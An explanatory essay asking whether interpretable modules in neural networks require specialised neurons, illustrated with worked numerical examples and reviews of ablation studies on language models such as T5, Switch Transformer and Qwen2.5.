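# Do interpretable modules in neural networks require specialised neurons?

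## Neurons, specialisation and modules

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds many numbers. Training sets the weights in these sums, so no engineer decides which part of the network will do which job. A trained language model can nonetheless do arithmetic, recall capital cities and make verbs agree with their subjects, and researchers want to know whether any of these abilities depends on its own part of the network. A network with such parts is modular, but researchers disagree about what can count as a part. Some look for groups of individual neurons that share a job, while others look for patterns of activity across all the neurons and hold that a network can be modular even if no neuron has a job to itself.

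### A layer as a vector

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A layer with three neurons might produce (1, 0, 2). This list is a point (a vector) in a space with one axis per neuron. A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of that vector, usually after the layer has applied its nonlinearity. A common nonlinearity is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Real layers can have thousands of neurons, but the same description applies.

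Much of the work on neurons in language models concerns feed-forward layers. These hold about two-thirds of the parameters of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write the output of such a layer as a sum with one term for each neuron:

FFN(x) = σ(w₁ · x) v₁ + σ(w₂ · x) v₂ + σ(w₃ · x) v₃ + …

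Here x is the input vector, wᵢ contains neuron i's input weights, σ is the nonlinearity, and vᵢ is neuron i's output vector. (The formula leaves out some constant terms.) Suppose x = (1, 2), and three neurons have input weights (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1). The weighted sums are 1, −1 and 2, and the ReLU turns them into the activations 1, 0 and 2. If the neurons' output vectors are (3, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1), the layer's output is 1 × (3, 0) + 0 × (0, 5) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 2). Deleting the third neuron removes only its own term and leaves (3, 0). Neurons look like the natural pieces of a network partly because an experimenter can delete one and know precisely what was removed from the output.

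The space can also be described using directions other than the axes. A direction is any fixed mixture of neurons, such as equal parts of neuron 1 and neuron 2, and a subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the architecture. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, as an example where they do not. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and undoing it in the next layer's weights produces an identical model. If a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, an arbitrary transformation can no longer be undone this way. The nonlinearity gives the layer what the researchers call a privileged basis, which can make the properties that a network represents more likely to line up with single neurons, but does not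 guarantee that they will.

### Selectivity and causal specialisation

A function here is a task or sub-task that the network performs, such as addition or subject-verb agreement. A neuron is selective for a function if its activity varies with or predicts that function more than it does other functions. Selectivity is a correlation, whereas causal specialisation is a stronger property that a component has if removing it impairs one function and spares the rest.

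*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) illustrates the difference with a car's speedometer, an example borrowed from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson. The needle tracks the car's speed almost perfectly, but it doesn't explain what moves the car, and removing it wouldn't change the speed.

Researchers use ablation to test whether a neuron helps produce a network's behaviour or only correlates with it. They set the neuron to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average, and check what the network then does worse. They can do the same to a set of neurons or to a subspace.

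In image classifiers, a neuron's class selectivity, meaning how much more it responds to one class of image than to the others, is only loosely related to its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes ablations of neurons that differed in selectivity. Most had little effect on accuracy, and the clearly selective ones were hardly more important than the rest. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that overall accuracy hides the damage. This objection has force because, in a test with a thousand equally common classes, losing a neuron that only one class depends on would lower overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. When the same paper measured accuracy class by class, selectivity became a reasonably good predictor of importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* reports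 a weaker relationship, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and the effect on the worst-hit class. Some highly selective neurons were critical to a class, but many others were unimportant.

Redundancy makes these results even harder to interpret. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a test that ablates one neuron at a time will score both as useless. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that redundancy may explain why selectivity looked more useful when several neurons were ablated together than when they were ablated one at a time. It also mentions a finding that ablating a class-selective neuron did hurt particular classes, but not always the class for which the neuron was selective, which is a problem for inferring a neuron's function from its selectivity.

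### Modules and double dissociation

The word "module" also has two meanings. A structural module is a set of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. A functional module is a set of neurons or a subspace that one function depends on and others do not. A functional module is interpretable if a person can recognise and name its function.

Béna and Goodman found in small neural networks that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional specialisation. Similarly, if a firm has offices in two cities, and staff talk constantly within each office but rarely between them, the offices are structural modules. They are also functional modules if one does the payroll and the other does the sales. But if each office does both jobs for its own half of the country, they are not functional modules, and closing either one would hurt both payroll and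 sales.

The standard test for functional modules comes from the study of brain damage. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients who could understand speech but could no longer produce it, and Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but incoherently and could not understand others. The two groups had damage in different areas of the brain. In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber called this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to area 1 impairs function A but spares function B, while damage to area 2 impairs B but spares A.

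Both halves of a double dissociation are needed because a difference in task difficulty could explain either one alone. Suppose that ablating part 1 of a network cuts its accuracy on task A from 95% to 50% and leaves task B at 94%. Part 1 may be the module for A, or A may be the harder task, which almost any damage would affect first. If ablating part 2 then cuts B to 50% and leaves A at 94%, difficulty cannot account for both results.

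Even so, a double dissociation is strong evidence rather than proof. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, point out that damage to one part of a complex system can disrupt a function that isn't located in that part, much as cutting a fuel line stops an engine. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites older work in which distributed networks produced double dissociations although they had no separable components in any strong sense. Artificial networks avoid some of the practical difficulties, because an experimenter can ablate exactly the same neurons repeatedly and record the activity of the whole network, while a neurologist must work with whatever injuries patients happen to have.

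### Neurons that do several things

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. It lists a few possible causes. The network may represent cats and cars along directions that are at right angles to each other but do not follow the neuron axes, so that every neuron helps represent both. Noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, may spread one property redundantly over many neurons. Or the layer may have fewer neurons than properties to represent.

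Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to combinations of task variables. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, described such neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Mixing can help a readout that only computes weighted sums of its inputs. Suppose one neuron encodes a and another encodes b, where each variable is either 0 or 1. The readout cannot signal whether exactly one variable is 1 using these two neurons alone. Adding a third neuron that encodes a × b makes this possible, since a + b − 2ab equals 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise. A third neuron that encodes a + b would not help, because the readout can already compute that sum. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reserves the term "mixed selectivity"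 for non-linear mixtures such as a × b. Artificial networks also develop mixed neurons. In a trained recurrent network, whose activity at each moment feeds into the next, *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found that about 22% of the units were selective for both the task rule and the sensory stimulus.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, and the layer represents it by a direction. For example, two neurons can represent three features by directions that point to the corners of a triangle: (1, 0) for feature 1, (−0.5, 0.87) for feature 2 and (−0.5, −0.87) for feature 3. The three directions can't all be at right angles to each other, because there are only two dimensions. (These two neurons have no nonlinearity of their own, so they can take negative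 values.) Neuron 1 responds to all three features, and neuron 2 responds to features 2 and 3.

To tell the features apart, a later layer could measure how far the activity points in each feature's direction and then apply a ReLU. When only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves exactly the right answer. When features 1 and 2 are both present, each comes out at only 0.5. When all three are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and the layer can't detect any of them. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at the same time. Elhage and colleagues saw this happen in training. With five features and two dimensions, their model represented only the two most important features, each in its own direction, when the features occurred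 often, but represented all five in a pentagon when each was absent 90% of the time.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition. Two features at right angles to each other, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, make both neurons polysemantic, but an experimenter could delete either feature's direction without affecting the other. This is impossible in the triangle, where deleting the direction of feature 1 lowers the measurement of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75.

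### The dispute

Zhang and colleagues write that "the functional specialization of neurons is the basis of modularity". They take their model from the brain, where they say each neuron is mainly specialised in one function and neurons with the same function cluster together. On this view, researchers should find modules by establishing what each neuron does and then looking for groups. In experiments on language models, they found such groups, along with some neurons that served more than one function.

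Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network can be modular even when its neurons are mixed. Researchers usually conclude that such a network is not modular, which Saha and colleagues say conflates two claims, "that individual neurons are not specialized, and that the network's computation is not modular". Each function may have its own subspace that is not aligned with the neuron axes. They add that superposition does not settle the question either, because it concerns how features share a space, whereas modularity concerns whether disrupting one computation can leave another intact. As evidence of modularity they require a double dissociation, with subspaces in place of brain areas.

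The two papers can agree about a network whose neurons are neatly specialised, but they disagree about one in which the search for specialised neurons has failed. If modularity depends on specialisation, that failure shows that the network has no modules. According to Saha and colleagues, it shows only that any modules the network has do not align with individual neurons.

Whether modules require specialised neurons affects how developers can monitor and edit a model. Suppose a developer wants to detect when a model is writing code, or to disable that ability without harming its ability to translate. If the neurons are specialised, the developer needs to identify the ones used for code. If the neurons serve both abilities and no other kind of module exists, an alarm on any of them will also go off during translation, and an edit to one ability will damage the other. The developer can then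 only test the model as a whole. If the two functions occupy separate subspaces, a linear transformation can convert the activations into coordinates that each belong to one function. The developer can monitor those coordinates, or set them to zero and convert back. However, the transformation has to be found, and a flexible enough search may return a division that plays no part in how the network works.

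## What it would mean for specialised neurons to be necessary

The statement that modules require specialised neurons can be a definition of the word "module", or a claim about what modules consist of, how researchers find them, how people understand them, or how they develop during training. Evidence against one of these readings may not count against the others, so each needs its own test.

### Five claims

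If a module is defined as a set of neurons with the same function, a network without specialised neurons has no modules, and no experiment could show otherwise. A critic can only argue that the definition excludes things that should count as modules. Herbert Simon's older idea of "near-decomposability", described in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), would support the critic. Simon claimed that complex systems with interconnected modules can adapt quickly because one module can change without affecting the rest. His idea places no particular requirements on the smallest parts. Neither side can appeal to a standard definition. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, call defining functional specialisation a challenging problem with no universally agreed solution.

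The composition claim is that a module can have a function of its own only if its neurons do. Unlike a definition, this claim could be false. A single module that passed a double dissociation without any specialised neurons would refute it. Wholes often have properties that their parts lack. For example, a heavy sack of sand contains no heavy grains. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) state in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that modularity can emerge in systems whose components are not modular.

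Neurons in a network can be compared to transistors in a microprocessor. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated a microprocessor, switched off each transistor in turn and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors seemed to matter only for particular games, as Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) recount in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. Jonas and Kording called this result "grossly misleading" because a transistor performs a simple operation that isn't specific to any game. The processor still has larger parts with distinct jobs, such as the circuit that does arithmetic.

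The identification claim is that researchers can find modules only by first finding specialised neurons. A method that divides up a network without classifying its neurons would refute this claim if its divisions passed a double dissociation on fresh data. Saha and colleagues search for subspaces with the aim of finding such divisions. A single success of this kind would not refute the weaker claim that looking for specialised neurons is the more reliable method. Testing that claim would require comparing how often each method misses real modules and reports false ones.

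According to the interpretation claim, people can understand a module only by understanding its neurons one by one. The claim would fail if people could describe what a module does, and predict its effect on new inputs, without describing any neuron. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example that comes close, an analysis of how the small language model Pythia 70M continues a numbered list. The units in the analysis are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Some directions in the first layer detected particular numbers, some in the next detected sequences of numbers, and some in the third detected increasing sequences. These fed a direction that promotes the next number. Mueller labelled the units by hand, and none was a neuron. However, each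 had a narrow function, so people may still need specialised units of some kind to understand a network.

The last claim is that neurons have to specialise before modules can form. A training run in which the modules settle while their neurons are still changing would count against this claim, and Zhang and colleagues report this pattern in two language models. Such a result wouldn't refute the composition claim, because a finished module could consist of specialised neurons even if they specialised after the module formed.

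### Four neurons and two functions

A small example shows how loosely modules can correspond to neurons. Suppose a layer of four neurons represents four features. Function A uses features a₁ and a₂, and function B uses b₁ and b₂. The neurons are linear, and the next layer recovers each feature as a weighted sum of their activations.

In the simplest arrangement, each neuron represents one feature. A 45-degree rotation mixes two features by replacing their values x and y with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. (Strictly, this also flips an axis, which makes no difference here.) Applying the same formula again recovers x and y. The table shows the activations when a₁ = 4, a₂ = 3, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1.

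| Arrangement | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | a₁ = 4 | a₂ = 3 | b₁ = 2 | b₂ = 1 |
| Rotation within each function | (a₁ + a₂)/√2 = 4.95 | (a₁ − a₂)/√2 = 0.71 | (b₁ + b₂)/√2 = 2.12 | (b₁ − b₂)/√2 = 0.71 |
| Rotation across functions | (a₁ + b₁)/√2 = 4.24 | (a₂ + b₂)/√2 = 2.83 | (a₁ − b₁)/√2 = 1.41 | (a₂ − b₂)/√2 = 1.41 |

Before any rotation, the next layer takes a₁ directly from neuron 1. After the rotation within each function, it computes a₁ as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and a₂ as (h₁ − h₂)/√2, where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i. Every neuron now responds to two features but still serves only one function. Deleting neuron 1 changes the readout of a₁ from 4 to 0.5 and that of a₂ from 3 to −0.5, but doesn't change those of b₁ and b₂. Neurons 1 and 2 still form a module for A, and neurons 3 and 4 one for B.

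The rotation across functions removes this division. The next layer must now compute a₁ as (h₁ + h₃)/√2 and b₁ as (h₁ − h₃)/√2, and it gets a₂ and b₂ from neurons 2 and 4 in the same way. These are its readouts after various removals:

| Removed | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The subspace for A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
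| The subspace for B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting any single neuron disturbs one feature of A and one feature of B by the same amount. Deleting neurons 1 and 3 together erases a₁ and b₁, and deleting neurons 2 and 4 erases a₂ and b₂. All 15 ways of deleting one or more of the four neurons damage both functions.

Removing a subspace is nearly as easy as deleting a neuron. To remove A, an experimenter subtracts the average activation of neurons 1 and 3 (2.83) from both, and does the same for neurons 2 and 4 (2.12). This leaves the activations 1.41, 0.71, −1.41 and −0.71. The readouts for A are now zero, and those for B are still 2 and 1. To remove B instead, the experimenter replaces both activations in each pair with their average. Together, these two removals produce a perfect double dissociation in a layer with no specialised neurons, the possibility that Saha and colleagues raised.

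One drawback of this arrangement is that, after the rotation, a later circuit that needs only A must read all four neurons instead of two. The arrangement also relies on the neurons having no nonlinearity. If each neuron applied a ReLU after the rotation, with a₁ = 1 and b₁ = 3, the ReLU would change neuron 3 from −1.41 to zero, and reversing the rotation would then give 2 for both features. This example doesn't show whether training ever produces such mixtures in a layer with a privileged basis.

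### Do neurons inherit the function of their module?

The composition claim might seem safer if modules have to be sets of neurons. If function A depends on such a set and function B does not, does it follow that each neuron in the set is specialised for A?

Part of this follows if experiments show that removing any subset of the module leaves B intact. A single neuron is a subset, so removing any one neuron would also leave B intact. But a module of 20 neurons has more than a million subsets, and experimenters usually remove only the whole module. B may then stay intact because the effects of individual neurons on it cancel out.

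Suppose two neurons carry the same value, h₁ = h₂ = a, and the outputs for A and B are y_A = h₁ + h₂ and y_B = b + h₁ − h₂. If a = 3 and b = 5, the intact network gives y_A = 6 and y_B = 5. Removing both neurons reduces y_A to 0 and leaves y_B at 5, so the pair looks like an ideal module for A. However, removing either neuron alone changes y_B, which falls to 2 without neuron 1 and rises to 8 without neuron 2.

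One could object that these ablations are unnatural. The two neurons are always equal in normal operation, so removing one puts the network into a state that no input would produce. Mueller repeats a similar warning from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda about a pair of neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. Setting each neuron to its average would put the pair at the centre, where it never is. The objection is reasonable, but it gives little support to the composition claim, because anyone who rejects single-neuron ablations for this reason also gives up much of the usual evidence that neurons are causally specialised.

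Cancellation also happens in networks that nobody designed to show it. Fakhar and Hilgetag used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons that played Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. They deleted its neurons and connections one at a time. Deleting neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections made little difference, but deleting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than deleting any other single connection.

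Neuron 0 represented the action "do nothing". An input from another neuron excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. When only the self-connection was deleted, the network output "do nothing" too often and the player froze. Deleting the exciting input as well restored normal play.

Brains can behave similarly. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* describes cats that had an attention deficit caused by damage to the cortex and recovered after a second lesion elsewhere in the brain. It also mentions rare human cases, including one in which damage to the left frontal lobe reversed a patient's neglect of the left side of space.

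Fakhar and Hilgetag extend their criticism to double dissociations, since these also compare lesions made one at a time. They instead use the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the difference a neuron makes when added to many different groups of the other neurons. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. In the example with two neurons, the contributions to y_B would be +3 for neuron 1 and −3 for neuron 2, which shows that they cancel. Because 19 neurons already form 524,288 groups, Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orderings. Estimating them for a layer with thousands of neurons is far harder.

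Redundancy causes a different problem. Let y_A = max(h₁, h₂), with h₁ = h₂ = 3, and suppose that B ignores both neurons. Removing either neuron leaves y_A at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0. The pair is therefore a module for A, but neither neuron is causally specialised, because removing it alone impairs nothing. Both neurons are still selective for A, so a correlational test would find them.

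Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that the term usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

It is less clear how common this is in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found backup components, which take over when another component fails, but had not yet shown a case in a large language model where several sufficient causes operate at once. The effects of causes in neural networks usually add together, so each cause makes some measurable difference.

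Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for redundancy by treating the connections into a component as inputs to a logic gate. An OR gate works if any input is present, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER sums them. To tell these apart, they combined two interventions, disrupting a connection while the model processes a normal input and restoring the connection's normal value while it processes an altered one. In the example with the maximum, removing one neuron leaves y_A unchanged, but restoring one neuron after removing both brings y_A back from 0 to 3.

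They applied this method to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Removing one connection into an OR gate had little effect on the output. Their sorting procedure partly guarantees this, because it classifies a connection as OR when disrupting it alone does little. A more informative result is that OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, whereas AND gates typically joined components with different functions. The components were attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) and whole feed-forward layers, so the experiment is evidence of redundancy among units larger than single neurons.

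A defender of the composition claim could use the restoring test instead, calling a neuron specialised if restoring it alone brings back A without affecting B. The redundant neurons would pass this test, but the neurons in an AND gate would fail it. If y_A = min(h₁, h₂), restoring one neuron after removing both leaves y_A at 0. Counting a neuron as specialised if it passes either the removal test or the restoring test still leaves counterexamples. If three neurons have the same positive activation and y_A is their median, removing one doesn't change y_A, and neither does restoring one after removing all three. A module can therefore perform a function that isn't revealed by removing or restoring its neurons one at a time.

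### What the examples settle

The composition claim is false as a matter of logic, whether modules are subspaces or sets of neurons. It could still be true of most trained networks. Training might tend to give each neuron one function, and cancellation might be rare, but only experiments can establish that.

We can settle less about the identification claim by logic alone. A neuron-by-neuron search would miss the modules in the layer rotated across functions, but removing them was easy only because the example specified where they were. A researcher who starts from a trained network has to infer the right directions from data, and has infinitely many subspaces to choose from instead of 15 sets of neurons. Arithmetic on small examples can't settle the interpretation claim, which depends on what people can understand, or the claim about time, which depends on how training proceeds.

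The remaining option is to define modules as requiring specialised neurons, which anyone is free to do. Under that definition, the unrotated layer counts as modular and the layer rotated across functions does not, although an experimenter can remove A or B cleanly from both.

### Specialised for a feature or for a function

Whether a neuron is specialised also depends on how finely researchers divide up what the network does. After the rotation within each function, neuron 1 responded to both a₁ and a₂, so it was specialised for function A but not for either feature. A neuron can also be specialised for a feature but not for a function. If a neuron responds only to digits, and the model uses digits for both addition and dates, deleting the neuron could harm both abilities.

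Zhang and colleagues divided three broad functions (understanding word meanings, recalling facts and performing language tasks) into 576 sub-functions, 529 of which consisted of telling apart two senses of a word. A neuron might predict several of these distinctions, and so be mixed across sub-functions but specialised in one broad function. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is coarse and that the functions unavoidably overlap.

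Han and colleagues recently found evidence of broad specialisation in six language models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "the key" (followed by "is") and "the keys" (followed by "are"). They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference and kept the top 0.1%. The top neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks came from the same domain, and by 3.0% when they came from different domains. When they replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative prompts, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

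These large differences suggest that the models have neurons that serve a broad domain. They are weaker evidence about narrower functions or single neurons. Most of a task's top neurons did not appear on the list for another task in the same domain. The ablations also disrupted all the neurons on a list together, so they cannot show that disrupting each one alone would leave the other domains unaffected. Redundancy could also affect which neurons are listed. Han and colleagues estimated importance with a linear approximation to the effect of replacing one neuron at a time. Chen and colleagues argue that approximations of this kind miss the inputs to OR gates entirely when they start from the normal prompt. If the same holds for neurons, the lists would leave out those that have a working duplicate.

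## Groups of specialised neurons in language models

Researchers who look for modules among a language model's neurons usually choose some functions and score every neuron for each one. They then check whether the high-scoring neurons for one function form a group that other functions don't depend on. A score can measure how well a neuron's activity predicts a function, how active the neuron is, or how strongly it affects the model's answer. These measures can pick out different neurons, and the same group can pass one test but fail another.

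### Neurons that predict a function

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues carried out an early search of this kind on two Google language models, T5 and Switch Transformer. Each of their 576 sub-functions was a choice between two labels. They used the 529 pairs of word senses, 39 kinds of factual relation, and eight language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For the factual relations, a neuron had to separate true statements from false ones.

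To score a neuron, the researchers ranked the texts by the neuron's highest activation on each and calculated the average precision of the ranking. Suppose four sentences contain the word "bank", two about rivers and two about money, and a neuron's activations rank them river, money, river, money. At each river sentence, we calculate what share of the sentences up to and including that one are about rivers. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. A neuron that ranked both river sentences first would score 1, and on the researchers' scale a neuron that carries no information about the difference scores 0.5.

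For each sub-function, Zhang and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons in every layer. In untrained models, the lists for two sub-functions overlapped by about 1%, as expected by chance. Training increased the overlap, most of all between sub-functions of the same broad function. Lists from different broad functions also overlapped more than chance. For example, some neurons appeared in lists for both facts and tasks.

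Neurons on the same list don't necessarily form a structure in the network. There are far too many ways to group thousands of neurons to try them all, so Zhang and colleagues used groups called experts. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts are smaller feed-forward blocks that sit side by side, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to one or a few of them. Switch Transformer has such layers by design, and the version in this experiment had 16 experts in each.

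T5 has ordinary layers, in which every neuron processes every token. Zhang and colleagues divided these layers into experts using a method from their earlier work, which groups a trained layer's neurons by the correlations among them. The converted T5 still computes every neuron, and grouping the terms of a layer's sum doesn't change the total, so its outputs are exactly the same as the original's. The method also makes no use of the 576 sub-functions when it groups the neurons, so any match between an expert and a function wasn't built in by the grouping.

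If the experts were unrelated to function, each sub-function's top neurons would be distributed among them at random. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of these neurons each expert contained. They called an expert functional if random placement had less than a 0.1% chance of producing a count at least that high. The table gives the share of functional experts in T5 and the corresponding share for random groups of neurons of the same size.

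| Grouping of T5's neurons | Word meanings | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained model, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained model, experts | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

The 25.2% for random groups is far above the test's expected false-alarm rate of 0.1% because the test treats the sub-functions as independent, while in a trained model many of them share the same top neurons. If one neuron is on the lists for 50 pairs of word senses, whichever group receives it gains 50 entries. The experts are only moderately better than random groups for word meanings, but far better for tasks. Switch Transformer shows the same pattern, with 35.4% for experts against 22.6% for random groups on word meanings, and 21.9% against 0.3% on tasks.

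Zhang and colleagues also tested one sub-function at a time, which avoids this problem. Random groups then passed 0.1% of the time, as expected, while T5's experts passed 3% to 4% of the time and Switch Transformer's 10% to 14%. This is solid evidence for grouping. But with 16 experts in a layer, the T5 rate means about one concentrated expert for every two layers, so many layers have no such expert.

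The concentration was also modest. T5's functional experts had 2.0 to 3.3 times as many top neurons as an even spread would give them, and Switch Transformer's had 1.5 to 1.6 times as many. Even at 3.3 times the expected number, only about 3% of an expert's neurons are top neurons for the average task, so most of its neurons are not specialists in any given task.

This evidence is correlational. To test whether the experts affected performance, Zhang and colleagues divided T5's layers into 96 smaller experts and ranked these by how well their neurons predicted four tasks. They then added random noise to the highest-ranked experts in the last four layers, where they had found the best predictors. Disturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, or about 3% of those in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about chance.

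Zhang and colleagues also disturbed the same number of individual neurons, choosing those with the highest scores wherever they were. When more than 6% of the neurons in those layers were disturbed, disturbing whole experts did more damage, even though an expert includes many lower-scoring neurons. They conclude that the neurons in an expert cooperate. Another possibility is that the highest-scoring neurons largely duplicate one another, so disturbing them leaves other contributions intact. Under either explanation, an expert's importance to a task did not come only from its highest-scoring neurons.

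The experiment falls short of a double dissociation. The noise also impaired performance on five tasks that were not used to rank the experts, which might mean that the experts serve language tasks in general, or that the model needs them for nearly everything. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have had to disturb the task experts and check whether the model could still recall facts and tell word senses apart, then disturb the neurons involved in those abilities and check whether it could still perform the tasks.

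For Switch Transformer, they restricted the router instead. In the last four layers, one version could use only a task's functional experts, and another could use only an equal number of the remaining experts. After a little further training on each task, the first version averaged 74.5% and the second 72.8%, compared with 73.2% for the unrestricted model. These gaps are small relative to the standard deviations for single tasks, which were as high as four percentage points.

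### Neurons that change the answer

A neuron can predict a function without contributing to it, so Han and colleagues scored neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Their six models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons each, too many to replace one by one for thousands of prompts. They used attribution patching, a method that estimates all the effects together. It works as follows:

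1. Run the model on an original prompt, such as "The keys on the table", and on an alternative, "The key on the table". Record every neuron's activation at the last token of each.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the original prompt ("are") over the right answer to the alternative ("is").
3. Calculate the gradient of this preference for each neuron, meaning how fast the preference would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. A single pass backwards through the network gives the gradients of all the neurons.
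4. Multiply the difference between the neuron's two activations by its gradient, and add up the results for all the pairs of prompts in the task.

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.4, its score for this pair is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Replacing its activation with the one from the alternative prompt should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.6. A neuron gets a score of zero if it detects plural nouns but has no influence on the verb, because its gradient is zero, or if it influences the verb but has the same activation for both prompts.

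The estimate assumes that a neuron's effect changes linearly with its activation. If the effect has levelled off at the current activation, the gradient is near zero, and the neuron gets a low score even if replacing its activation would change the answer. Han and colleagues therefore used the scores only to choose neurons, then tested them by ablation.

They used eight language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning tasks and nine social reasoning tasks. These domains correspond to networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. To compare two tasks' lists of top neurons, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. For lists of 1,000 neurons, the 12.9% overlap within domains means two tasks share about 229 neurons, and the 3.0% overlap across domains means they share about 58.

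Two random lists of 1,000 neurons from a pool of a million would share only one on average. Tasks from different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, though many fewer than tasks from the same domain. This difference was large enough that when Han and colleagues automatically grouped the tasks by the overlap of their lists, the groups largely matched the four domains. The match scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

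The ablations provide stronger evidence than Zhang and colleagues had, because Han and colleagues tested every list on tasks from all four domains. Ablating a list lowered performance by an average of 25.9 percentage points within the same domain and 2.5 points in other domains (23.5 and 2.7 points when the six models' separate results are averaged). These averages exclude the task that supplied the list, so they measure only effects on other tasks.

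The clearest separation was a double dissociation between language and reasoning. Ablating the neurons for a language task lowered performance by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on reasoning tasks, while ablating the neurons for reasoning tasks lowered performance on language tasks by 0.4 points. Ablating the neurons for formal reasoning also had a much larger effect within the domain (a drop of 32.0 points) than outside it (3.0 points). For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

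However, these ablations added misleading evidence as well as removing the neurons' usual contribution, because they used activations from the alternative prompt. When the right answer was "are", the neurons supplied evidence for "is". The researchers also tried setting the neurons to zero and to their average activation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

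| Neurons ablated | Alternative activations | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 8.5 / 0.7 | 6.2 / 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 6.2 / 0.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.6 | 1.9 / 0.6 |

The pattern holds in every row, but the losses are much smaller. Han and colleagues prefer the alternative activations because zeros and averages can put a network into a state that it never normally reaches. That is a good reason for their choice, but the smaller losses still imply that the function depends on more than the listed neurons, even though those neurons have a strong and fairly specific influence on the answer. With its top neurons for a formal reasoning task switched off, the model kept most of its ability on other formal reasoning tasks.

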